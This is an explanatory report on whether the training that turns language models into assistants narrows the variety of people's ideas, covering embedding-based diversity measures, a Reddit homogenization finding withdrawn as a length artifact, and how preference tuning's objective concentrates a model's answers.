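# Does the alignment of AI assistants reduce the collective diversity of human ideas?

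## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers train them further to respond helpfully to requests, and many people now use them to draft texts and think of ideas. *Collective diversity* is how much a group's ideas or texts differ from person to person. *Homogenization* is a fall in collective diversity. The question is whether the training that turns a language model into an assistant causes homogenization among the people who use it.

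### Better stories, fewer plots

Suppose ten people each write a short story about a discovery at sea. Working alone, they come up with eight plots. Two of them write about a message in a bottle, two write about a ghost ship, and the other six each have a plot nobody else thought of. Readers rate the stories 5 out of 10 on average.

Now suppose that all ten writers ask an assistant for an idea first. Every writer gets a better rating, and the average rises to 7. But five write about a lighthouse keeper who finds letters from her future self, three write about a sunken library, and only the other two each have a unique plot. The ten stories now have four plots instead of eight, and of the 45 possible pairs of stories, thirteen share a plot instead of two.

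A reader who rates one story at a time cannot notice this, because every story's quality rating can go up while the set becomes more repetitive. Rating originality would not help either. The lighthouse plot may well be rarer in published fiction than a message in a bottle. If so, each of the five writers has moved further from earlier work. In *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) call this novelty, the distance of one work from some reference set, and distinguish it from diversity, which only a set of works can have. They think much of the disagreement over whether AI enriches or impoverishes culture comes from confusing the two.

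The writers can't tell whether their ideas have become more alike any better than the readers can. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The convergence paradox* that a pool of work can narrow while a particular author feels original, and that someone can also feel boxed in by sameness when plenty of variety is available. So neither asking users nor looking at the list of ideas one person gets will settle the question. An assistant might offer each of the ten writers five very different plots, but if it offers everyone the same five, some writers will still end up with the same plot.

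The question arose from experiments such as the one in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). Writers with access to AI-generated story ideas produced stories that readers judged more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. The result, a *base model*, holds a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on model training, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because one quiz question usually follows another in the text it learned from.

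Post-training is everything developers do after this. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides it into three methods.

*Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)* trains a model on example requests paired with good answers. The training raises the probability that the model assigns to each next word of the good answer, until the model's own answers take on the form of the examples. After SFT, a model asked the question about France replies that the capital is Paris. People wrote most of the early example answers, but other models now write many of the examples. Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning version of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).

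In *preference tuning*, a judge compares two answers to the same request and picks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such judgments to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to predict what the judges would prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. In some versions of preference tuning the judge is an AI model, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lambert notes that SFT pushes the model towards one given text, word by word, whereas preference tuning works on whole answers and also trains the model to avoid certain kinds of answer.

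*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)* replaces the judge with a program. The model attempts a mathematics problem several times, the program checks each final answer, and training raises the probability of the successful attempts. Training on code works the same way, with software tests as the check. No program can check in this way whether a story is good, so any effect of RLVR on stories would have to come from training on other tasks.

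The textbook order is SFT, then preference tuning, then RLVR. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) followed it for their main models in *Olmo 3*. Unusually, they also released the training data and the model saved after each stage, so outsiders can examine what each stage did. Another variant, RL-Zero, applies RLVR directly to the base model.

Real training recipes vary more than the textbook order suggests. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, had SFT and RLHF but no RLVR. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers chose RLVR over RLHF because a program could check the answer to every task in their reinforcement learning data. Verma notes that developers often skip preference tuning when they train models for reasoning or for multi-step tasks with tools. The recipe in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) starts with distillation,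 in which the model learns to match a teacher model's word-by-word probabilities. A single reinforcement learning stage then uses both reward models and automatic checks. By Lambert's account, several 2026 models come from training specialist models separately and then distilling them into one. For models like these, there may be no clear answer to which stage caused a given effect.

### What "alignment" refers to

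In AI safety, alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Researchers who study the diversity of model outputs use the word for the training itself, but they disagree on how much of a model's training it covers.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, use "aligned" broadly. They compare a base model with four further-trained versions and call all four aligned, including one that had only SFT. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, use the term only for models trained with RLHF or RLAIF. Most of the models they label "non-aligned" have had SFT and follow instructions. Both teams included models from Tulu, another line of open models. West and Potts count the SFT-only Tulu model as aligned, while Murthy, Ullman and Hu count its counterpart from an earlier generation as non-aligned.

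The definition of alignment can change the answer. If SFT did all of the narrowing and preference tuning did none, a comparison like West and Potts's would show that alignment reduces diversity, the kind of comparison Murthy and colleagues mostly make would show no effect, and both would be correct. In this report, *assistant alignment* means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, which covers SFT, *preference tuning* and later reinforcement learning.

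The remedy depends on the answer too. Developers could change what the judges reward if preference tuning is the cause, but a wider range of example answers might help more if the cause is SFT. A finding about preference tuning doesn't directly apply to an assistant like Mellum 2, which never had RLHF.

### Variety of ideas and variety of style

A claim that AI makes writing "more similar" could refer to ideas or to style. Two of the lighthouse stories would be alike in ideas if they shared a plot, even if they had no sentences in common. Stories with unrelated plots could still be alike in style, for example if both opened on the smell of salt and closed with a character letting out a breath she didn't know she was holding.

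*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) lists what can converge when people write essays with AI: claims, themes, examples, narrative elements and phrasing. All of these except phrasing are mainly about ideas. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, measure ideas and phrasing separately. They summarize each essay as a list of key points and count how many are distinct across essays, then count how often the same strings of words recur. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studies computer programs, where the two are easier to distinguish. Two programmers can use the same method but write quite different code, or use very different methods but write near-identical code for the routine parts.

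In a poem or an advertising slogan, the wording is a good part of the idea, so we shouldn't expect a sharp boundary between the two. The distinction still affects how much a finding matters. A company that collects product proposals from its staff loses little if they all have the same tone, provided the products differ, but a fiction magazine might care a great deal about the tone.

The training stages may also differ on this point. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. If that is right, preference tuning might narrow how a model writes more than what it proposes. But a judge who prefers one story to another may be responding to its plot, so preference tuning could narrow ideas too. The distinction between style and ideas also matters for measurement, because the similarity scores that many studies use can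 reflect both.

### The links that must all hold

The core of the suspected mechanism is Padmakumar and He's hypothesis that people adopt suggestions from the same model, which dilutes their own voices and leads different writers to produce similar content. Getting from this hypothesis to the claim that alignment reduces collective diversity takes five links, and each could fail while the others hold.

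1. Training narrows the model. After assistant alignment, the model's answers to one and the same request have to vary less than the base model's did. The name for this is *diversity collapse*, and it is a fact about a model. No user has entered the picture yet.

2. Different users get similar suggestions. Repeating one request many times is a laboratory procedure. Real users word their requests differently, paste in their own drafts, mention their own interests, and may use assistants from different companies. The narrowing has to survive all of that.

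3. Users adopt what they get. A writer can ignore a suggestion, rework it beyond recognition, or treat it as the obvious idea to steer clear of. Say that two writers have a 40 percent chance of receiving the same plot, and that each independently keeps the suggested plot half the time. The chance that both write that same plot is then only 10 percent. It also matters how many people use an assistant in the first place, which is the variable that *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) puts at the centre. If two of the ten writers use one, there is a single pair in which both have drawn on it. If five do, there are ten such pairs, and if all ten do, there are 45.

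4. The pool contracts compared with what people would have produced otherwise. People repeat each other without any help from AI, as the two ghost ships show. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, therefore count only the excess: the overlap among a model's outputs beyond the overlap among unaided people doing the same task. In the invented example the right figure is eleven extra pairs, not thirteen. By this standard a model could be much narrower than its own base model and do no harm, so long as its outputs were still at least as varied as people's. "Otherwise" needs some care as well. Someone without an assistant might have searched the web or copied a template, and those are shared sources too.

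5. Alignment is responsible, and not AI use as such. Any source that many people consult will tend to pull them together. Youngblood and colleagues put it in terms of sampling: when many people draw from one model, each draw tends to land near the ideas that the model finds most probable. That would be true to some degree of a base model as well. Blaming alignment therefore takes a comparison between people who use an assistant and people who use a base model, with a group that uses neither as the baseline. Padmakumar and He ran an experiment with these three groups, using GPT-3 as the base model and InstructGPT as the assistant. Since InstructGPT's training recipe combined SFT with RLHF, a difference between those two groups could implicate assistant alignment as a whole, but it could not single out preference tuning.

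## How variety across people is measured, and how the measures mislead

Experiments produce hundreds of texts and websites produce millions, so most researchers compare them with software rather than by hand. The software turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates how close the lists are. Much of the evidence on homogenization relies on these similarity scores, which can be badly misleading. For example, one finding about ChatGPT's effect on political discussion turned out to mostly reflect the length of people's comments.

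### From texts to a score

An *embedding* is the list of numbers, usually several hundred, that a neural network called an encoder produces for a text. You can picture the list as an arrow. *Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With a good encoder, texts about similar things get arrows that point in similar directions. In a set of product ideas for students described in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026), the embeddings of an adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser are close together, while the embedding of a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack is far from both.

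The standard measure for a whole set is the average cosine over all pairs of texts. For n texts whose embeddings x all have length 1, it is

H = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ xᵢ·xⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives xᵢ·xⱼ. For arrows of length 1, this equals the cosine of the angle between them. A higher H means less collective diversity.

Three texts might have embeddings of only two numbers each: A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1). The cosine of A and B is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. For B and C it is 0.6, and for A and C it is 0. The formula counts each pair twice, once in each order, so the sum is 2.8. Dividing by 3 × 2 gives H = 0.47.

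Doshi and Hauser used a measure similar to H: the cosine between each story's embedding and the average embedding of all the other stories in the same experimental condition, multiplied by 100. Without the multiplication, A, B and C score 0.45, 0.99 and 0.32, an average of 0.58. Averaging embeddings cancels part of what is peculiar to each, so this measure usually gives higher scores than H, and scores on the two measures can't be compared. The 100-point scale can also mislead, because the scores of stories people wrote without AI spanned only about 8 points.

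Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed a different approach from ecology, where biologists express diversity as an effective number of species. They put the similarities between all n items in a table, divide it by n, and find the eigenvalues λ of the result. The eigenvalues add up to 1 and describe how the set spreads over independent directions. The Vendi score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. It equals n if the items have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For A, B and C the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which gives a Vendi score of 1.89, so the three texts are about as varied as 1.89 completely different ones.

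An effective number such as the Vendi score is more useful than an average for comparing sets that are already varied. If a large set of texts is split equally between two unrelated ideas, the average dissimilarity is about 0.5. With four ideas it is 0.75, with eight 0.875, and with sixteen 0.94. The Vendi score doubles at each step, whereas the average hardly changes once a set is fairly varied.

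Researchers can also measure variety without embeddings, by sorting the ideas into categories and counting the categories. In the invented example of the ten writers, the number of plots fell from eight to four. If each plot's share of the stories replaces the eigenvalues in the Vendi formula, the result is an effective number of plots, which fell from 7.6 to 3.2. The effective number fell further than the plain count because half of the assisted writers chose the lighthouse keeper.

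According to *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), human judgments of similarity are subjective, and practical for pairs of ideas but not for pools of 100, which contain 4,950 pairs. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) instead used a language model to sort ideas into categories. For fitness products they used 28: nine kinds of fitness, nine psychological needs and ten product forms. A portable dumbbell set for use on holiday counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. They then counted how many categories, and how many combinations of them, a group's ideas covered. This method ignores wording, but it also misses any difference that the categories leave out, and every new task needs a new set of categories. A model can also judge similarity directly, but according to *StructSim* (2026), such judgments are unstable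 and too expensive for large sets of ideas.

### What a cosine reflects besides ideas

Deng and colleagues used categories because cosines depend on wording. Two people gave nearly the same advice, to eat fruit every day, but one listed particular fruits, and the cosine was only 0.37. A language model proposed a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Cosines can therefore exaggerate how much more alike the models' ideas are, since people word even similar ideas differently and models reuse wording across different ones. Deng and colleagues found that both methods ranked the conditions in the same order, but the standardized gap between people and the model was two to three times as large with embeddings.

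Terwiesch and colleagues checked for the same problem and found less of it. The average cosine similarity was 0.22 among their human product ideas and 0.41 to 0.43 among GPT-4's. They had a language model rephrase all 400 ideas and measured again. This should have closed the gap if quirks of human phrasing had produced it, but 80 to 90 percent of it remained. This result may be compatible with Deng and colleagues', because people could also vary more than models within Deng and colleagues' categories, in which case some of the extra gap that embeddings show is real. Either way, the finding that people vary more than models looks secure, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

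Answers to the same prompt also share a topic and a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a typical cosine similarity of about 0.7 even between answers that expressed different ideas. This is one reason researchers disagree about the right baseline for judging models.

Average cosine may be a poor summary even of what the encoder captures. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on sets of 10,000 items whose diversity they controlled. They varied the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them, and how different the categories were. For stories, the categories would be plots. Average pairwise distance, which rises as H falls, did well on simulated data, but its correlation with the correct ordering was only about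 half as high on sentences from Wikipedia. Several measures, including the Vendi score, did better on all three aspects, and Su and colleagues advise against using average pairwise distance.

That advice may be too strong for this topic, because the tests used single sentences from an encyclopedia, and the ranking of measures may differ for stories or product ideas. The same measure also did better or worse depending on the encoder. With an encoder designed to capture writing style, none of the measures could track variety of topic. So whether a score reflects ideas or style depends partly on the encoder.

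### The Reddit finding

In August 2026 Fengming Liu, a researcher at the University of Chicago, posted a study of 6.06 million comments from two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, covering 2019 to 2025. Right-wing users of r/AskConservatives had seemed to be growing more varied in what they wrote, but after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 the variety of their comments fell below that trend. Left-wing users of r/AskALiberal showed much less change. Liu concluded that AI had narrowed the speech of right-wing users more than that of left-wing users.

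Three months later, Liu and Shu (2026) showed in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that comment length could account for most of this asymmetry. The original study had calculated H with DeBERTa-v3, an encoder not trained to judge whether texts are similar. It produces a vector for each word or word fragment, and Liu had averaged these to get one embedding per comment. Embeddings made this way all point in nearly the same direction, so two random comments from the forums have a cosine of 0.92.

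If A, B and C in the toy example are given an additional component that all three share, and it makes up 90 percent of each arrow's squared length, H rises from 0.47 to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.47, or about 0.95. At 95 percent, H is 0.97, even though the texts' content has not changed. The shared component makes up more of a longer comment's arrow, because averaging over more words cancels out more of what is peculiar to each comment.

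To measure the effect of length alone, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The authors and topics were the same at every length, but H rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. This increase is about eight times the break of 0.0081 that the original study had reported. Sentence encoders, which are models trained specifically to compare texts, do not always remove the effect of length. With one of them, BGE, H rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With another, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

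The average comment by right-wing users in r/AskConservatives shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. H fell as the comments got shorter, which looked like growing variety, and levelled off when they stopped shrinking. Because the statistical model had projected that H would keep falling, the levelling off showed up in the results as a jump towards sameness.

Liu and Shu then used a placebo to estimate how much of the asymmetry comment length could explain. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, taken from any group and any month. This preserved the lengths of each group's comments in each month, but the text was otherwise unrelated to who was writing or when. The placebo data still produced 81 percent of the asymmetry between the two camps. A stricter version, which built every month from one fixed pool of comments cut to that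 month's actual lengths, reproduced 78 percent.

In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, Liu (2026) withdrew the finding and redid the analysis. Liu sorted all the comments into five length bands, calculated H within each band using mpnet, and averaged the five values. The estimated shift among right-wing users after ChatGPT fell from 0.96 to 0.13 standard deviations of the earlier monthly scores, and the new estimate has a 95 percent interval from −0.21 to 0.48. The new analysis is less informative about the difference between the camps. The estimate is close to zero, but the test could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 3.5 standard deviations.

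The results also depended on the starting date. When Liu began the series in 2021 instead of 2019, both camps in r/AskConservatives became more uniform after ChatGPT's release, and the left-wing users changed more. Liu also tried more than 2,000 other dates as the supposed turning point, and ChatGPT's release did not stand out. Under the new measure, left-wing and right-wing comments still became more like each other between 2019 and 2022, but this convergence ended before ChatGPT's release.

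The original study was reasonably careful by the usual standards, and its result held up under several statistical designs and at monthly, weekly and daily resolution. But all of those analyses used the same measure of similarity, so they could not reveal a fault in it. Liu had also reported, as supporting evidence, that a measure of word variety narrowed more on the right, but this too was a problem with the measure, because the narrowing turned out to reflect a narrower spread of comment lengths.

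### Stack Exchange, and the effect of the news

On Reddit the problem came from comments getting shorter. Liu and Shu found that longer answers caused a similar problem in their study of 575,000 answers from eight Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, written between 2018 and early 2024. Answers had grown from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux, both technical sites. On these two sites, H calculated with DeBERTa jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after November 2022, but the length placebo jumped even further, by 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations. Without the placebo, the jump in H could easily have been reported as evidence that ChatGPT had made technical answers more alike. After Liu and Shu accounted for length, no encoder showed homogenization on the technical sites.

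Scores can also change because people are discussing the same events. Liu and Shu picked 30 political events in advance and looked at the Reddit forums week by week. Comments from different threads became more alike in the week of an event and the week after, but this effect was gone by the sixth week. When they removed the week's dominant topic from the embeddings, similarity did not go up, so the shared topic explained the rise. The largest spike in r/AskALiberal came in the week of 7 October 2023. A before-and-after comparison around ChatGPT's release would count that week as part of the AI era.

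### Which studies are at risk

Liu and Shu searched for other studies that measure homogenization or diversity with embeddings. They coded 31 and rated how exposed each was to the length problem, placing ten at medium risk or higher.

| Type of encoder | At risk, comparisons at one time | At risk, comparisons over time |
|---|---|---|
| Language model not trained to compare texts | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
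| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Sentence encoder | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

Fourteen studies, including Doshi and Hauser's experiment, used a commercial service or a sentence encoder to compare groups at a single point in time, and none of them was at risk. An unsuitable encoder makes even a comparison at a single point in time risky, particularly if one group writes longer texts. For example, one of the studies at risk compares essays whose length differs between the experimental conditions.

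Studies that follow a website or a type of document over time are more vulnerable to errors caused by text length, because length changes for many reasons and a good encoder only reduces the problem. They include work on petitions, online reviews and university admissions essays. Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of the 12 studies of change over time had adjusted its similarity scores for length. Liu and Shu's risk ratings are judgments based on the published methods. A high rating means that the error could have occurred, and checking whether it did would require the original data.

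### A correction that can reverse a real effect

A common remedy for the shared component is centring, which means subtracting the average embedding of all the texts from each text's embedding, and then usually rescaling the result to length 1. Liu and Shu tested this on the 293 stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment. Access to AI ideas was randomly assigned to writers in that experiment, which is a good reason to think the convergence it found was real.

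Without centring, stories by writers who had access to one AI idea were more alike than those by unaided writers under all three encoders, by 0.58 to 1.03 standard deviations on the pairwise measure. The effect appeared even with DeBERTa, so a strong experimental design can make up for a poor encoder. The AI-assisted stories were also 10 to 17 percent longer. After controlling for length, the effect under DeBERTa on the story-level measure was 0.21 standard deviations, with weaker evidence (p = 0.06).

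After centring and stretching, the result reversed under every encoder. The AI-assisted stories appeared more varied than the others, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

The stretching causes the reversal. It is like standing in a town square and noting the compass direction of everyone around you, but not their distance. A crowd packed tightly around you lies in every direction, so it looks scattered. People spread across the farms north of town all lie roughly to the north, so they look close together. The AI-assisted stories are like the crowd because they lie near the overall average, and two thirds of the stories in that average come from the AI conditions. When Liu and Shu skipped the stretching and measured each story's squared distance from its own group's average, the original effect returned, at 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations.

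### Checks for reading a study of this kind

- Look for the score of two unrelated texts. If it is already around 0.9, differences in meaning have very little room to show up.
- Find out whether the encoder's developers trained it to compare texts, and whether it captures ideas or style.
- Compare the length of the texts across groups or periods. If it differs, the study should compare texts of similar length or report a length-only placebo.
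- For a change over time, ask what else changed, such as the news or the mix of people writing, and whether the result survives a different starting date.
- If the researchers centred the embeddings, look for the uncentred result as well. Be suspicious if the two point in opposite directions.
- Prefer studies that use several kinds of measure and chose them in advance. The research team behind *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), for example, committed beforehand to a set that included several encoders and measures of word overlap.
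- Read a few of the pairs that the software scored as most alike, if the study prints them, and see whether they share an idea or only a way of putting it.

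## Why preference tuning concentrates a model on fewer answers

Alignment training is suspected of reducing the diversity of human ideas by first making a model's answers less varied. We have a mathematical reason to expect less varied answers from preference tuning. Its standard objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how often a perfectly trained model would give each answer. Under common settings, the model would give one of a few answers nearly every time.

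### The objective and its solution

Let x be a request, such as a request for a story about a discovery at sea, and let y be one complete answer. A language model π gives each possible answer a probability, π(y|x), and the reward model gives it a score, r(x,y). If developers trained for a high score alone, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore add a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, π_ref, which is usually the model as it was just before preference tuning. The aim is to maximize

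E[r(x,y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E is the average over the model's own answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible model under this objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

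where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, note that some algebra turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Training can't change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*. DPO has the same objective, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out.

The solution takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that depends on the reward, and rescales. For any two answers, Z(x) cancels out:

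π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] × exp((r₁ − r₂)/β).

The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with their reward gap divided by β, so a small β magnifies small gaps. If two answers have equal reference probabilities and rewards that differ by 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1, and 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.01. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as a common value for β, which would make the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

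A reward gap of 0.1 can reflect a very slight preference. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). On that scale, a gap of 0.1 means judges pick the higher-reward answer 52.5 percent of the time. Developers can rescale rewards, though, and halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. We can therefore infer little from a value of β unless we also know the scale of the rewards.

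### A preference for familiar text

Requests for stories or product ideas often have many answers that are about equally good. If the rewards were exactly equal, the formula would preserve the reference model's proportions among those answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the rewards differ even when the answers are about equally good, because of *typicality bias*. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters give conventional answers higher marks than they merit.

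Zhang and colleagues measure how typical a text is by the probability that a base model gives it. They then write the reward as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that does not depend on the answer. When this reward goes into the solution, the exponential and the logarithm cancel, which leaves

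π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x,y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Typicality bias therefore raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. This is much like lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its next word, except that the power applies to whole answers.

Suppose that four plots are equally good and that the reference model proposes them 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time. If two users each ask once, the chance that they get the same plot is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 30 percent. Let α be 0.5 and β be 0.1, so γ is 6. Raising the four probabilities to the sixth power and dividing each result by the sum of all four gives 83.8, 14.9, 1.3 and 0.02 percent. The chance that two users get the same plot rises to about 72 percent. If the ten writers from the earlier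 example each asked once and used the plot they got, the expected number of matching pairs out of 45 would rise from 13.5 to about 33.

The result is very sensitive to β:

| β (with α = 0.5) | γ | Share of the most typical plot | Chance that two users get the same plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 47% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 53% | 39% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 84% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 96% | 92% |

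*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) helps explain why a penalty for leaving the reference model allows this much sharpening. The paper splits the KL penalty into two parts. One rewards text that has a high probability under the reference model, and the other rewards spreading probability over many answers. Both have weight β, and with no other reward they balance exactly at the reference model's own distribution. Typicality bias adds α to the weight on probable text and nothing to the weight on spread, so the ratio of the two weights becomes (α + β)/β, which is γ.

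Preference tuning need not favour conventional answers, but with typicality bias an unusual answer has to be much better to compete. When β is 0.1, the 10 percent plot needs a reward advantage of 0.14 to become as likely as the 40 percent one without typicality bias, and 0.83 with it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these advantages correspond to judges free of the bias preferring the unusual plot about 53 percent and 70 percent of the time, respectively.

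### How strong is the bias?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more predictable to a base model got the higher helpfulness rating more often than expected by chance. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable than the other had odds of about 1.4 to 1 of getting the higher rating. When they added the pairs with unequal correctness and controlled for the difference, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

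The same pattern appeared in four other preference datasets, one of them judged by GPT-4. The preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54 to 62 percent of pairs. AI judges may well share the bias, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that they favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. More data would not help much either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve typicality bias, because the judgments themselves contain the preference.

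The evidence that raters favour predictable text seems fairly good, but it is less clear that this preference is a bias. Answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and organization, and clear writing may be easier to predict. If so, part of α measures real quality. The assumption that reward keeps rising with probability also can't hold everywhere. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* notes that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range, and that human writing is not at the most probable end.

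A bigger problem with using the estimates to predict how much a model will narrow is that their units differ from those in the formula for γ. The α of 0.5 in the four-plot example looks close to the measured values, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the *average* log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). The formula uses the log-probability of the *whole* answer, which is the sum over all its tokens. For 100-token answers, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the sum. With β at 0.1, γ is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the chance that two users get the same plot rises from 30 percent to only 30.5 percent. With β at 0.001, γ would still be 6.7. The data therefore support a positive α, but the 72 percent in the example is an illustration and shouldn't be read as a prediction.

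The example also treats each plot as a single text, whereas the formula applies to exact wordings. If one plot has a total probability of 40 percent, split evenly over forty wordings, and another has 10 percent, split evenly over two, each wording of the rarer plot is five times as likely as any wording of the common one. With γ at 6, the rarer plot ends up almost 800 times as likely as the common one. Sharpening over texts could therefore favour plots with stock phrasing over plots that are common but told in many ways. The derivation predicts less variety among texts, but concluding that there is less variety among ideas requires a further assumption.

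### When judges disagree

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when people have different preferences. Suppose 51 percent of judges prefer one answer and 49 percent prefer another. A model trained to maximize reward with no penalty would give the majority's answer every time, because that answer earns a slightly higher reward.

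The KL penalty prevents this but carries the reference model's leanings over into the tuned model. With β at 1 and a reward model that reproduces the judges' preferences perfectly, the tuned model's odds of giving one answer over another are the judges' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If the reference model gives the first of two answers 90 percent of the time and 60 percent of judges prefer the second, the tuned model's odds in favour of the first are 9 × (40/60), or 6 to 1, so it still gives that answer 86 percent of the time. If the reference model's leaning is extreme enough, the judges' preferences hardly affect the result. Xiao and colleagues call this *preference collapse*, in which the model virtually disregards minority preferences.

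A smaller β also magnifies the majority's preference. If the reference model is neutral, a 51 percent majority gets 60 percent of the answers when β is 0.1 and 98 percent when β is 0.01. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* proves more generally that standard RLHF and DPO can amplify majority preferences by several orders of magnitude.

Xiao and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model describes people's choices, that the language model can represent any distribution, and that training reaches the exact optimum. They want the language model's answers to match the proportions in which people prefer them, which does not guarantee variety. If 99 percent of people preferred the same plot, a perfectly matched model would be very repetitive.

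Their main argument also explains less about diversity collapse than the name suggests. If judges are evenly split between two answers, the tuned model keeps the reference model's proportions exactly, however lopsided, and so loses no variety. If judges prefer the rarer answer, tuning makes the two more balanced. Tuning removes variety when it magnifies reward gaps or when judges share the reference model's leanings, as they do under typicality bias.

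Xiao and colleagues found extreme leanings in practice when they had two open language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, generate pairs of answers. In most pairs, the reference model gave one answer a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since each additional token lowers the probability of the whole text. This makes the finding hard to apply to ideas, because a short and a long telling of the same plot can have very different probabilities, and so can two texts from a model whose output is varied.

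### A target with a single peak

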